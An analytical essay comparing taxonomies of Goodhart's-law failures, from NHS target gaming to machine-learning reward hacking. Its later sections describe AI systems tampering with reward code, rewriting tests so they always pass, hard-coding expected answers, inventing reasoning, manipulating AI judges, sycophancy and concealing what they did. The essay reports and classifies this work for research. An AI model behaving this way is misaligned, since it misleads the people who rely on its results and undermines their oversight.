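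In a 2018 draft post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim hoped that the list was exhaustive and non-overlapping but was unsure of either. The published paper calls the list "conceptually complete", with three stated limits, and makes no claim about overlap.

The paper's examples mostly involve two parties, or several well-meaning ones. It leaves out agents who manipulate others indirectly and groups of agents who coordinate to manipulate a system. If three contractors agree to take turns submitting the only serious design, the city suffers a failure that no contractor could cause alone. This is a large omission for a list of multi-agent failures, and Manheim accepts that larger groups may require more specific classes.

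The paper also leaves out factors that compound a metric's failure, such as feedback loops in which a system's own outputs seem to confirm its predictions. Finally, it excludes failures that do not directly involve over-optimizing a metric, such as a system picking up biases from its training data. Applied consistently, this last exclusion would remove coordination failure from the paper's five modes, because the models of it have no metric either.

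The modes overlap. The commenter on the companion post saw input spoofing and goal co-option as special cases of adversarial misalignment, which seems right, since both exploit something missing from the victim's model of the opponent. Manheim also moved the Campbell's law model from one mode to another. The draft puts it under goal co-option because the agent makes the regulator's selection serve a new goal. The paper puts it under adversarial optimization and reserves goal co-option for control of the victim's systems. This is clearer because it separates exploiting a scoring system from breaking into it.

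Incentives were the main dividing line in 2018, but they no longer define any mode. The 2019 paper treats payments to other agents as something that can create or worsen any of the failures. This avoids having to decide whether the contractor's fee counts as an incentive, but it leaves the tax example and the Fannie Mae bonuses, which prompted the complaint about breadth, without a category of their own.

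### Are these all single-agent failures?

Replying to that complaint, Manheim wrote that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failure modes, caused by misaligned goals or coordination failures. This explanation fits accidental steering well. A single fishing company with enough boats could have emptied the lake, and the failure would have been extremal either way. The explanation also fits the noisy readings, which make an ordinary regressional failure worse, and fake reviews, which raise a proxy without improving the restaurant.

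The single-agent categories don't describe every multi-party failure. Suppose a city's scoring system measures the quality of road designs perfectly and picks the best one, but a hacker changes the name on the contract before the city signs it. The city gets a bad road because of sabotage, even though its proxy tracks its goal and it selected correctly. Manheim's list includes this as output interception, a form of goal co-option.

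Coordination failure is the more important exception because it needs no attacker. If one company owned all three fishing fleets, it would bear the full $1,500 cost of each extra tonne and would have no reason to land it for $1,000. Merging the agents therefore removes the failure. In the threshold example, merging the agents would leave the danger in place if the new owner didn't know where the threshold was.

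## What had management and public administration already classified?

Writers on management had been listing the ways performance measures go wrong for about six decades before Garrabrant's 2017 post. They studied employees, hospitals and government agencies, so nearly every item on their lists involves an agent who responds to a regulator's measure.

One early list is V. F. Ridgway's *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements* (1956). According to a summary by the retired professor James R. Martin, Ridgway grouped the problems by how many measures an organization used. With a single measure, people work on whatever it counts. Interviewers at a public employment service, whose managers counted their interviews, rushed through them and placed very few applicants in jobs. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked easy ones as the deadline approached and left urgent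 ones waiting. With several measures, each person has to judge whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. A weighted total removes the need for that judgment, but one that the Air Force used lowered morale and set crews against each other.

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) updated a well-known 1975 article about organizations that reward the behaviour they are trying to discourage. In one example, an insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because customers complained when the company paid too little but seldom when it paid too much.

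Kerr suggests four causes of such mistakes. Managers like simple numerical criteria, they overemphasize behaviour that is easy to see, and they sometimes put fairness ahead of efficiency. The fourth cause is hypocrisy, where the people giving the reward are getting what they really want, though not what they say they want. This is not a Goodhart failure, because the proxy serves their actual goal.

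### Smith's eight consequences

In *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, the economist Peter Smith (1995) identified eight ways in which published performance data can do harm. The examples below come from that paper and from two later works on Britain's National Health Service (NHS), *The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) and *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* (Goddard and Smith, 2001).

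| Consequence | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Concentrating on what the scheme measures and neglecting the rest | Managers put money into cutting waiting lists, and unmeasured services may suffer |
| Suboptimization | Pursuing local objectives at the expense of the whole organization's | Benefit offices resist new computers because retraining threatens their targets for settling claims quickly |
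| Myopia | Concentrating on the short term | Doctors avoid a costly drug that helps smokers quit, because the savings come years later |
| Measure fixation | Pursuing success as measured, not as intended | Hospitals employ a "hello nurse" to greet emergency patients within the five-minute target |
| Misrepresentation | Manipulating data so that reported behaviour differs from actual behaviour | A hospital leaves out clinics with an absent consultant when it calculates waiting times |
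| Misinterpretation | Drawing wrong conclusions because many things affect a measurement | Officials blame a clinic for missed appointments that depend on who its patients are |
| Gaming | Altering behaviour to gain a strategic advantage | Doctors prescribe few generic drugs in the baseline year to get an easier target for the next |
| Ossification | Paralysis caused by an overly rigid system of measurement | Gynaecologists avoid a new technique because it would lower their day-surgery rate |

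Smith uses "gaming" more narrowly than most later work, which applies the word to almost any manipulation. Smith attributes both gaming and misinterpretation to a controller who cannot process performance data correctly. Under Garrabrant's classification, the source of gaming would be the agent who exploits the data.

Goddard and Smith later added complacency, in which an organization stops trying to improve because it compares well enough with others. Some hospital managers admitted they could probably do better but were happy to stay in the middle of the rankings, where nobody would notice them.

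Goddard and colleagues heard of such practices in 41 interviews at eight NHS hospital trusts and the bodies that oversaw them. Staff described entering a procedure second on a patient's record, because official returns counted only the first and their hospital was under pressure to do fewer of that procedure. A medical director had suggested making up the figures on complaints, a misrepresentation meant only to save five hours of paperwork, not to improve the score. We can't tell from these interviews how common such practices were, because they covered only eight trusts, which regional officials had chosen.

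*The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) describes a survey of 104 British head teachers, whose comments covered every one of Smith's consequences except ossification. The paper is mainly about measures that become less informative over time, and it takes four processes from earlier work by Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta. In positive learning, everyone improves until the measure no longer separates good performers from bad. In selection, better performers replace the worst ones, with the same effect. Perverse learning means discovering what the measure covers and manipulating it, and suppression means ignoring differences in performance.

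### Targets for English ambulances and emergency departments

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, took three kinds of gaming from the history of Soviet planning and looked for them in the English NHS. A ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's performance, so managers avoid beating the target by much. A threshold effect occurs when performance clusters near a target, because anyone already above it can do worse and still meet it. Output distortion means meeting a target by neglecting important things that nobody measures.

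From 2001 the government published a star rating for each NHS organization in England, based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers with poor ratings risked dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so Bevan and Hood could compare England with them as well as with its own past.

Reported performance improved greatly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target began to count heavily towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales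 and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some of this reported improvement did not happen. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of responses declined fairly smoothly as times got longer. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which suggested that staff had recorded slightly slower responses as within the limit. The share of emergency calls that services counted as life-threatening also varied, from less than 10% to more than 50%.

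Some emergency departments brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Patients may really have been seen faster in those weeks, but the figures were a poor guide to the rest of the year. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency. Others moved trolleys into hallways and classified them as beds.

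The clearest case of output distortion comes from an eye department that met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

The evidence for threshold effects is weaker. Bevan and Hood infer that ambulance services aimed to meet the target but not exceed it, because their results clustered around 75%. That is plausible, but services might also have stopped there because further improvement was expensive. Waiting times show more clearly how a threshold could do harm. Suppose five patients wait two months for surgery and five wait twelve, and a new target sets a limit of nine. A hospital that makes all ten wait eight and a half months raises the share treated within the limit from 50% to 100%, but the average wait rises from 7 months to 8.5.

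Bevan and Hood say that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was real, because no one systematically audited the data. The studies they cite found gaming in between 7% and 33% of organizations, but these studies checked different things, so the range isn't an estimate for the NHS as a whole. Patient surveys offer a partial check, since hospitals could not edit the answers. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours in an emergency department rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later, when the official figure was 96%. LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked in reducing English waiting times. The surveys and the comparison with the rest of the UK support that view, though neither shows what happened to care that had no target.

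### Sorting the lists into the four categories

The following table matches each item to the closest of Garrabrant's categories. "Adversarial, causal" means that an agent raised the proxy in a way that did not raise the goal.

| Item | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Adversarial, causal | Staff move effort to whatever the regulator measures |
| Suboptimization | Adversarial, causal | One unit improves its score at another's expense |
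| Myopia | Adversarial, causal | Managers improve this year's score at the expense of later years |
| Measure fixation | Adversarial, causal | Greeting patients does not treat them |
| Misrepresentation | Adversarial, causal | Staff change the record but not the service |
| Threshold effect | Adversarial, causal | Cases near the target gain and others lose |
| Output distortion | Adversarial, causal | Providers cut unmeasured services |
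| Perverse learning | Adversarial, causal | Agents learn what the measure covers and manipulate it |
| Ratchet effect (Smith's gaming) | Adversarial, but a poor fit | Managers hold the proxy down |
| Misinterpretation | Partly regressional | Observers mistake luck or circumstances for performance |
| Selection of better performers | Regressional | A narrower range weakens the correlation |
| Positive learning | None | The goal improves |
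| Complacency | None | The agent stops optimizing |
| Suppression | None | People ignore what the measure shows |
| Ossification | None | Practice changes but the measure does not |

Eight of the fifteen items get the same pair of labels, although a manager would want to tell them apart. Tunnel vision harms unmeasured services, suboptimization harms other units, myopia harms future patients, and a threshold effect harms people whose cases are far from the cutoff. An auditor can catch misrepresentation by comparing records with events, but will find nothing wrong with the records of a hospital that employs a hello nurse.

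Categories in the older lists also overlap, as Goddard and Smith acknowledge. Keeping patients in an ambulance is measure fixation from the hospital's point of view and suboptimization from that of the whole health service. Bevan and Hood define output distortion as neglect of unmeasured work, but use a similar phrase for falsified response times, which Smith would call misrepresentation.

In some cases it is also unclear who the regulator is. A finance director at a health authority, which was supposed to hold hospitals to account, told Goddard and colleagues that the authority had colluded with the local hospital trust to misreport efficiency figures. Bevan and Hood describe a similar pattern in the Soviet Union, where supervisors knowingly allowed gaming because their superiors judged them by the same indicators. Garrabrant's adversarial model has one regulator who wants G and one agent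 who wants something else. The health authority is both a regulator of the hospital and an agent of the ministry, and it wants a high M as much as the hospital does.

### Agents who hold the proxy down

A Goodhart failure usually pushes the measured result up, but the ratchet effect leads managers to hold it down. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark about Soviet industry that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

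Suppose three hospitals could treat 1,020, 1,100 and 1,250 patients a year, and a ministry sets each a target of 1,000. If next year's target will equal this year's total, all three have a reason to treat only about 1,010. If they do, the two larger hospitals will together treat about 330 fewer patients than they could. This happens even though the ministry's proxy, the number of patients treated, is exactly what it wants to increase. The hospitals have falsified nothing and neglected nothing that the ministry failed to measure.

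The case fits the adversarial category only if we count the ministry's second use of the same number. The ministry treats this year's total as a proxy for capacity, meaning how many patients a hospital could treat, and sets next year's target accordingly. The relationship between the total and capacity collapses, because three hospitals with very different capacities now report the same total. The hospitals have exploited the ministry's use of the proxy, as the adversarial definition requires. But unlike the agent in Garrabrant's model, nobody has chosen options with a high M.

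The model also leaves out the future, which matters for the ratchet effect because managers hold back only if they expect to be in post when the next target arrives. Myopia occurs when managers expect to leave before the consequences catch up with them. One chief executive told Goddard and colleagues that a predecessor "got out of here before it hit the fan". Keeping managers in their jobs longer should therefore reduce myopia but strengthen the ratchet effect, even though both are adversarial failures.

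Real cases can have mixed motives. A medical director in the same interviews described a trust that started near the top of the efficiency table and then planned to move down it, because the table rewarded improvement. The director also thought that simply working staff harder was the wrong way to become efficient. Other hospitals kept their figures bad for immediate gain, since trusts with long waiting lists received extra money. Some chief executives said it was fairly easy to lengthen a list when funds were available.

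Bevan and Hood point out that a ministry can avoid the ratchet effect by setting one target for everybody, regardless of past performance, but this encourages threshold effects because the best hospitals can then relax. Individual targets based on past performance bring the ratchet effect back.

### Measures that outlive their purpose

Smith's ossification differs from an extremal failure, though in both an old relationship between proxy and goal stops holding. To see the difference, suppose a gynaecology department treats 100 patients, 80 in day surgery and 20 with an overnight stay. Its day-surgery rate is 80%, and a higher rate is better as long as the alternative is a night in hospital. Then a new technique lets doctors treat 50 of the day-surgery patients in an ordinary outpatient clinic, which is better still. If the figures exclude outpatients, they now cover only 30 day cases and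 20 overnight stays, and the rate falls to 60%.

The relationship changed because someone invented a technique, not because of optimization, and nobody pushed the rate to an extreme. The case resembles a causal failure in reverse, because adopting the technique raises the goal in a way that lowers the proxy.

A department that cares about its rating may therefore refuse to adopt the technique. Its rate stays at 80%, and past data will still show that departments with higher rates give better care. The only loss is an improvement that never happened. This may be one reason the head teachers did not mention ossification, since people rarely notice innovations they haven't made.

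A measure of police performance can become less accurate even if the police don't change their behaviour. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a Dutch study of the percentage of crimes that the police solved. The percentage was falling even though the police were arresting more offenders and the courts were punishing more. Crime had become more violent, which the indicator ignored, and more offenders were acting in groups, so each arrest solved fewer crimes. The indicator became less accurate because of these changes in crime, not because of optimization.

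### Mistakes in reading a measure

Misinterpretation is partly a failure to allow for luck. Bevan and Hood note that death rates in surgery are about 2%, so one extra death can transform a surgeon's record for the year. Suppose every surgeon performs 100 operations a year and every patient has exactly a 2% chance of dying. Each year, about one surgeon in seven will have a death rate of at least 4%, and about one in eight will have no deaths. A hospital that recruits a surgeon with no deaths should still expect a rate of 2% next year. Expecting a lower rate would be a regressional mistake, because the hospital would have selected on a noisy score and taken it at face value.

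A newspaper that condemns the surgeons at the bottom of the table makes the same error without selecting anyone or optimizing anything. People can also misinterpret a measure for reasons other than chance. Geert Bouckaert and Walter Balk's 1991 list of 13 "diseases" of productivity measurement includes an example that van Thiel and Leeuw repeat, in which northern Britain seemed to have more fires than other parts of Europe because it was better at counting them. Neither case is a Goodhart effect, because the proxy was just as misleading before anyone acted on it.

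Misinterpretation can still lead to a Goodhart failure. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once their patients' death rates were public. A surgeon who expects readers to misunderstand the figures has good reason to avoid high-risk patients, even though they often have the most to gain from surgery.

### Longer lists, and what they leave out

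Lists of this kind have grown steadily. In *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems*, Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues (2026) start from a list of 20 consequences that Russell Mannion and Jeffrey Braithwaite drew up for the NHS. Studying Italian health care, they confirmed consequences earlier researchers had reported and added three more, including measurement overload.

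Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, identified 48 unintended consequences after reviewing 41 papers and analysing interviews with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario. Some are benefits, such as pride in good results. They define gaming as changing one's behaviour to look better, which would exclude Smith's doctors who deliberately did badly in the baseline year.

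Measure fixation, tunnel vision, misrepresentation and gaming were the most common problems in the papers, while people interviewed in Ontario talked more about paperwork, low morale, contradictory priorities, and assessments that penalized the wrong organizations. Gaming may have been rarer there, or people may have been reluctant to admit to it, since the interviewer worked with the agency that ran the system. Paperwork is a real burden of measurement, but a proxy can take a lot of work to collect and still track its goal perfectly.

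Smith's eight consequences, Bevan and Hood's three and Mannion and Braithwaite's 20 don't include regressional error, which occurs even when everyone is honest. If a hospital's score is half quality and half luck, this year's best hospitals will on average lose half their lead next year, and the worst will improve by a similar amount. A ministry relying on these lists might blame the decline on complacency and credit the improvement to its threats. But this kind of luck can't explain the English ambulance figures, because the worst service in the later year did far better than the worst in the earlier one, even if it was a different service.

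Extremal failure has no clear counterpart among the fifteen items in the table either. Most of the research behind these items looked at how staff respond to targets, so it was unlikely to find a proxy that fails at high values even when everyone is trying to help.

The lists also include consequences without modelling how they arise. Smith concluded that the philosophy behind performance indicators rested on inadequate models of production and control. Economists had already begun to build better models. Bevan and Hood cite one from 1991, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, of incentives that leave out important parts of a job. In that model, neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion.

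Even a much simpler model adds something to the name "tunnel vision" by showing that the harm can start small and then grow. Suppose a department divides 100 hours between a measured service and an unmeasured one, and the benefit of each is the square root of the hours it receives. With 50 hours each, the measured benefit M is 7.1 and the total benefit G is 14.1. Moving 14 hours to the measured service raises M to 8 and lowers G only to 14, so a manager who checked for harm at this point would find almost none. Moving the other 36 hours as well raises M to 10 but lowers G to 10.

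## How do classifications of reward hacking in machine learning compare?

Machine-learning researchers have drawn up lists similar to those from public administration, but for AI systems responding to numerical rewards and tests rather than people responding to targets. Few of these machine-learning lists use Garrabrant's categories, and most sort failures by something other than mechanism.

### Two earlier schemes

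*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, lists six sources of reward hacking. Many of its examples involve a robot that cleans an office.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
| Complicated systems | A bug somewhere in a large program gives the agent a route to extreme rewards |
| Abstract rewards | A learned reward model gives a very high score to something that deserves a low one |
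| Goodhart's law | A robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain |
| Feedback loops | An advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular |
| Environmental embedding | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score |

Goodhart's law is only one item on the paper's list. The paper uses the name only for cases where a measure seems highly correlated with success until a system optimizes it strongly, and it calls feedback loops a special case of the law. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition would cover most of the list. For example, the number of messes a robot sees normally tracks the number that exist, but this relationship collapses when the robot closes its eyes.

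The bleach example could fall into two of the four categories. A robot that scrubs the office with far more bleach than anyone has used before has an extremal problem. One that pours bleach down the drain has a causal problem, because it raises the proxy without cleaning anything.

The paper traces reward hacking to six sources, all general conditions that make a good reward hard to write. It was arguing against the view that each hack is one designer's mistake and has little in common with the others. Because the conditions are general, several can apply at once. For example, a robot that covers its own camera exploits both its partial view of the office and its ability to reach its own sensor.

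*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) instead sorts proxies by how their definitions differ from the goal. In misweighting, the proxy and the goal include the same considerations but weight them differently. For example, the goal of a traffic system might be short journeys and gentle acceleration, while its proxy gives acceleration too little weight. In an ontological error, the proxy measures the same concept differently, such as by using average speed instead of average journey time to measure congestion. In a scope error, the proxy covers only part of the relevant domain. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

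Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game. As they made the AI models larger, the true reward fell in one of four misweighting cases, three of four ontological cases and the only scope case. These are too few cases to show which type of error is worst. The result also depends on how optimization is increased. In the video game, a misweighted proxy did no harm as models grew, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

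In one traffic simulation, AI models controlled a car trying to join a highway. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger models stopped the car before it could merge. Suppose 20 cars travel at 50 miles per hour if the car merges, but 19 travel at 60 and one is stationary if it doesn't. Not merging raises the average speed from 50 to 57, but the stationary car never reaches its destination.

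The correlation between proxy and true reward was strongly positive in most of the cases, including some where the true reward fell. This is possible because Pan and colleagues measured the correlation across 30 runs of a single policy. Suppose a small model's runs score between 4 and 6 on both rewards, and a larger model's runs score between 7 and 9 on the proxy but between 1 and 3 on the true reward. The two rewards can be perfectly correlated within each model, even though switching to the larger model lowers the true reward.

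The boundaries between the three errors are not sharp. Pan and colleagues class one pandemic proxy as an ontological error because it left out the political cost of restrictions. Giving political cost a weight of zero would produce the same proxy, and that sounds like misweighting.

The same proxy error can also cause failure through different mechanisms. A city might score journeys with a proxy that underweights acceleration. If it used the proxy only to choose among recorded journeys, some of the chosen journeys would be fast because their drivers accelerated hard, which is a regressional failure. If it trained a driving program on the proxy, the program might accelerate harder than any recorded driver, which would be an extremal failure.

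### Matching the categories to stages of design

In 2019 the DeepMind researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to connect the four categories to an existing classification of AI safety problems. That classification distinguished what designers want (the ideal specification), the objective they state (the design specification) and the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour (the revealed specification). Krakovna and Kumar added two intermediate steps, model and implementation.

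The last column below applies the five specifications to Rocks and Diamonds, a simulated world where an agent should deliver diamonds to a goal area.

| Specification | Meaning | In Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A perfect description of what the designers want | Deliver diamonds and do no damage on the way |
| Model | The best reward function that the chosen formalism can express | The best reward that depends only on where objects are |
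| Design | The reward function the designers choose | One point for each diamond in the goal area |
| Implementation | The code that runs, including the code for the environment | A program whose reward settings the agent can change |
| Revealed | The objective that the agent's behaviour suggests | Deliver rocks |

Failures can arise in any gap between neighbouring specifications, and Krakovna and Kumar matched three of the four gaps to a category.

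The gap between ideal and model is an example of regressional Goodhart. Even the best reward function a formalism allows usually has its maximum at a slightly different point from the true goal's, so an agent that maximizes the reward also selects for the difference between the reward and the goal.

The gap between model and design is extremal, and it contains two problems. In specification gaming, which Krakovna and Kumar class as a change of regime, the intended behaviour scores better than anything similar to it, but something very different scores better still, as when a boat in a racing game circles for points instead of finishing. In a side effect, which they class as model insufficiency, the intended behaviour gets the highest score, but so do many others, because the reward leaves out something that matters. For example, if a robot's reward doesn't depend on whether each of ten vases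 ends up whole or broken, 1,024 outcomes tie for the highest reward, and only one leaves every vase whole.

Side effects fit the extremal category well if optimization makes the damage more likely, for instance because the fastest route runs through the vases. A clumsy robot that breaks a vase while earning a mediocre reward is a weaker fit, because it hasn't reached an unusual proxy value and anyone who watched it briefly would have seen the problem.

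The gap between design and implementation is causal, and Krakovna and Kumar place tampering here. Suppose Rocks and Diamonds contains two diamonds and eight rocks. An agent that follows the designers' reward can earn at most 2. If it changes the reward settings so that rocks count rather than diamonds, it can earn 8 without delivering a diamond. In a causal diagram, the number of diamonds and the reward settings both have arrows into the reward, and the agent has acted on the settings. It could also tamper with the human feedback it learns from, its own observations or a shutdown button.

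The last gap, between implementation and revealed behaviour, covers robustness failures, such as an agent that does something dangerous while exploring. Krakovna and Kumar give this gap no category of its own. Training may also produce a system that pursues its own objective, a problem they first placed in the previous gap and later moved to this one. Any of the four categories can describe how that objective relates to the training objective. For instance, a system that behaves well only to deceive its trainers would be adversarial.

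The mapping is too narrow in matching causal failure only with tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical household robot that minimizes visible clutter by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. This failure is causal by Garrabrant's test, because a room that happens to have little visible clutter is probably tidy, but one the robot has arranged to look that way may not be. However, the robot's code does exactly what its designers specified, so the mapping places the failure between model and design and calls it extremal.

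Krakovna and Kumar were unsure whether the model specification separates regressional failures from extremal ones, since a badly chosen formalism could depart from the ideal in systematic ways that cause extremal failures. They also couldn't assign adversarial failure to a single place. An adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal, so adversarial failure could appear anywhere between the ideal and the implementation. The same overlap arises when we apply the four categories directly to cases.

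Krakovna later wrote that the mapping still seemed right, and that the parts hardest to match had usually involved the concepts that were most confusing to begin with. But few people had discussed it or proposed alternatives, and Krakovna concluded that connecting different maps of safety problems was less valuable than expected. The low interest suggests that other researchers didn't need such a mapping for their work, but it is weak evidence about whether the mapping is correct.

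*AI Finds A Way*, which Krakovna also co-authored, uses a much simpler division between flawed rewards and environments that allow something the designers meant to forbid. Designers usually fix the first by changing the reward and the second by changing the environment. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment define a task together. For example, if an agent keeps collecting the same coin because it reappears, the designers could stop rewarding repeat collections or stop the coin from reappearing.

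### Sorting by what the system exploits

Some schemes sort failures by the part of the system that an AI exploits. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separated reward gaming, where an agent exploits a badly specified reward, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. It then divided tampering by the component involved, such as the feedback, the observations, the code or the memory that stores the reward.

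The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts only failures that lower the true objective. It has a broader classification scheme with four levels.

| Level | What the system exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that go with high scores | Padding an answer to make it longer |
| Representation | An evaluator that can't tell real work from a shortcut | Inventing the reasoning behind a correct answer |
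| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the reward model or AI judge | Writing text that manipulates the judge |
| Environment | Tools, logs, tests or sensors | Rewriting a test so that it always passes |

The survey derives these levels from what it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to three forces. The first is objective compression. People care about many qualities of an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, but training reduces them to a simple score, so very different answers can get the same score. The second is optimization amplification, in which training pushes a model towards answers that score well for the wrong reasons. The third is co-adaptation, in which the model and its evaluator adjust to each other and may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

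Suppose a program checks only the final answers to mathematics problems. A model that reasons honestly gets 60% of them right. Another recognizes familiar patterns, guesses and invents the working afterwards, and gets 65% right. The program gives a correct guess the same credit as a correct derivation, so training favours guessing, which scores higher.

Compression and amplification add little to Manheim and Garrabrant's general picture, in which someone optimizes an imperfect proxy. Co-adaptation adds more, because none of their basic models includes a proxy that changes in response to the system it scores. But the evidence that co-adaptation preserves blind spots is mixed. The survey cites research in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimization, although the benefit shrank with each round.

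The survey presents the four levels as an escalation that follows from greater capability and stronger optimization. The classification doesn't depend on this claim about how systems develop. A weak agent with permission to edit its tests can start at the environment level.

The levels also overlap. The survey's table lists sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, only at the feature level. But the text describes a deeper form at the representation level, in which a model argues for the user's belief and omits the evidence against it. An answer that begins with "you're right" and continues with a one-sided argument belongs at both levels.

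*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* also sorts exploits by location, in this case by the protection each one defeats. Its examples come from AI agents that did alignment research. Some agents called tests directly, which defeats the isolation between an agent and its tests. Others ran a method many times with different random seeds and shared only the best result, which exploits weak control of random variation. Sharing only the best result is a regressional failure, as when a job applicant takes a test five times and submits the best score.

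### Sorting by behaviour

Other researchers sort failures by what an AI system visibly does. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows for testing programs that detect reward hacking. The rows include honest responses for comparison, and many pair a hack with an honest response to the same prompt, so the total isn't a count of hacks.

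They read through the source datasets and found that the behaviours fell into six groups:

- **Output style gaming:** padding an answer or otherwise improving its surface to raise a score.
- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with the user regardless of the facts.
- **Evaluation gaming:** passing an automated check without a real solution, for example by storing the expected answers in the code.
- **Environment exploitation:** changing the surroundings of a test, such as its time limit.
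- **Reward tampering:** rewriting the mechanism that computes the reward.
- **Deception:** concealing what the system did or how it got a result.

Quan and colleagues say that the order is not a scale of severity. They translated most of their labels from those already in the sources. One dataset of coding tasks had 54 subcategories, which they merged into the new scheme. Another described each cheat in words, so they searched the descriptions for terms about style or metrics. In a third, human reviewers had sometimes given a run several labels, and they used a fixed order of priority to choose one.

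This method makes a large collection possible, but the category can depend on where an example came from. In one dataset, an agent's removal of the substantive check from a test file counts as reward tampering, while in the dataset with 54 subcategories, modifying a test counts as evaluation gaming. Quan and colleagues also map one source's label for ignoring the task's instructions to "test modification", which describes a much more specific behavior.

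A category's test items can also all come from a single dataset. Of the detectors that covered all the test data, the four strongest classified between 98% and 100% of the reward-tampering items correctly. Half of those 334 items are examples of honest behavior, and all of them seem to come from one arithmetic game, because the category has exactly as many test items as that game's dataset. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the detectors would notice tampering elsewhere. The same detectors classified between 54% and 72% of the environment-exploitation items correctly, but that category had at most 43 items.

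The six categories can only cover behaviour that was already in a dataset. Quan and colleagues added two datasets after their experiments, which fitted into the same categories but needed further subcategories, including one for loopholes in a task's specification. The labels record only whether a hack occurred, so a padded letter of recommendation counts the same as an attempt at sabotage.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, deals with overlap more directly. The benchmark gives AI agents tasks that take many steps, and rules applied to the agents' logs assign each exploit to one or more of six categories:

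- **Leakage:** taking answers from files that are not part of the task.
- **Tampering:** changing the code or settings used for scoring.
- **Sequence manipulation:** skipping required steps or inventing their results.
- **Proxy gaming:** exploiting the program that reads the output.
- **Special-casing:** writing a solution that works only on visible checks.
- **Denial of evaluation:** crashing or stalling the scoring program.

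If a run fits several categories, Thaman records them all and uses a fixed rule to choose a main one, so a reader who disagrees with the rule can still see the other labels.

### Location, behaviour and mechanism

A single location or behaviour can involve any of the four mechanisms. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its usefulness plus 1 point for every 100 words. The following failures would all count as output style gaming because they exploit a surface feature.

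- A developer chooses between two existing answers. One has 300 words and a usefulness of 6, so it scores 9. The other has 600 words and a usefulness of 5, so it scores 11 and wins. This is regressional, because the developer has selected partly for the error.
- A model adds 400 words of repetition to the 300-word answer. Its score rises from 9 to 13 without making it more useful, which is causal.
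- Training produces 3,000-word answers, although the people whose ratings shaped the reward model never saw one longer than 800. Readers can no longer find the information they need. This is extremal.
- A rival company learns that a public ranking uses this reward model and pads its own model's answers to win customers. This is adversarial.

Conversely, the causal category covers all four of the survey's levels. Padding an answer, inventing its reasoning, manipulating the judge and rewriting the test can each raise the proxy by a path that does not raise the goal. Similarly, eight different items in the older lists from public administration received the same pair of labels.

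The table below places each scheme's classes under the closest category. "Several or none" means that the class doesn't point to a single category.

| Scheme | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial | Several or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | | Goodhart's law; abstract rewards | Partially observed goals; environmental embedding | | Complicated systems; feedback loops |
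| Pan and colleagues | | | | | Misweighting; ontological; scope |
| Krakovna and Kumar | Ideal to model | Model to design | Design to implementation | Any gap from ideal to implementation | Implementation to revealed |
| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | | | Representation; environment | | Feature; evaluator |
| Quan and colleagues | | | Evaluation gaming; environment exploitation; reward tampering | Deception | Output style gaming; sycophancy |
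| Thaman | | | Leakage; tampering; sequence manipulation; proxy gaming; special-casing | | Denial of evaluation |

Only Krakovna and Kumar, who set out to find a place for every category, have an entry under regressional. Most other schemes start from observed misbehaviour, which doesn't include picking an option with a lucky score. The two behaviour-based schemes also have no entry under extremal. A log records what an agent did, but not whether its situation was unlike those the designers had in mind when they chose the reward.

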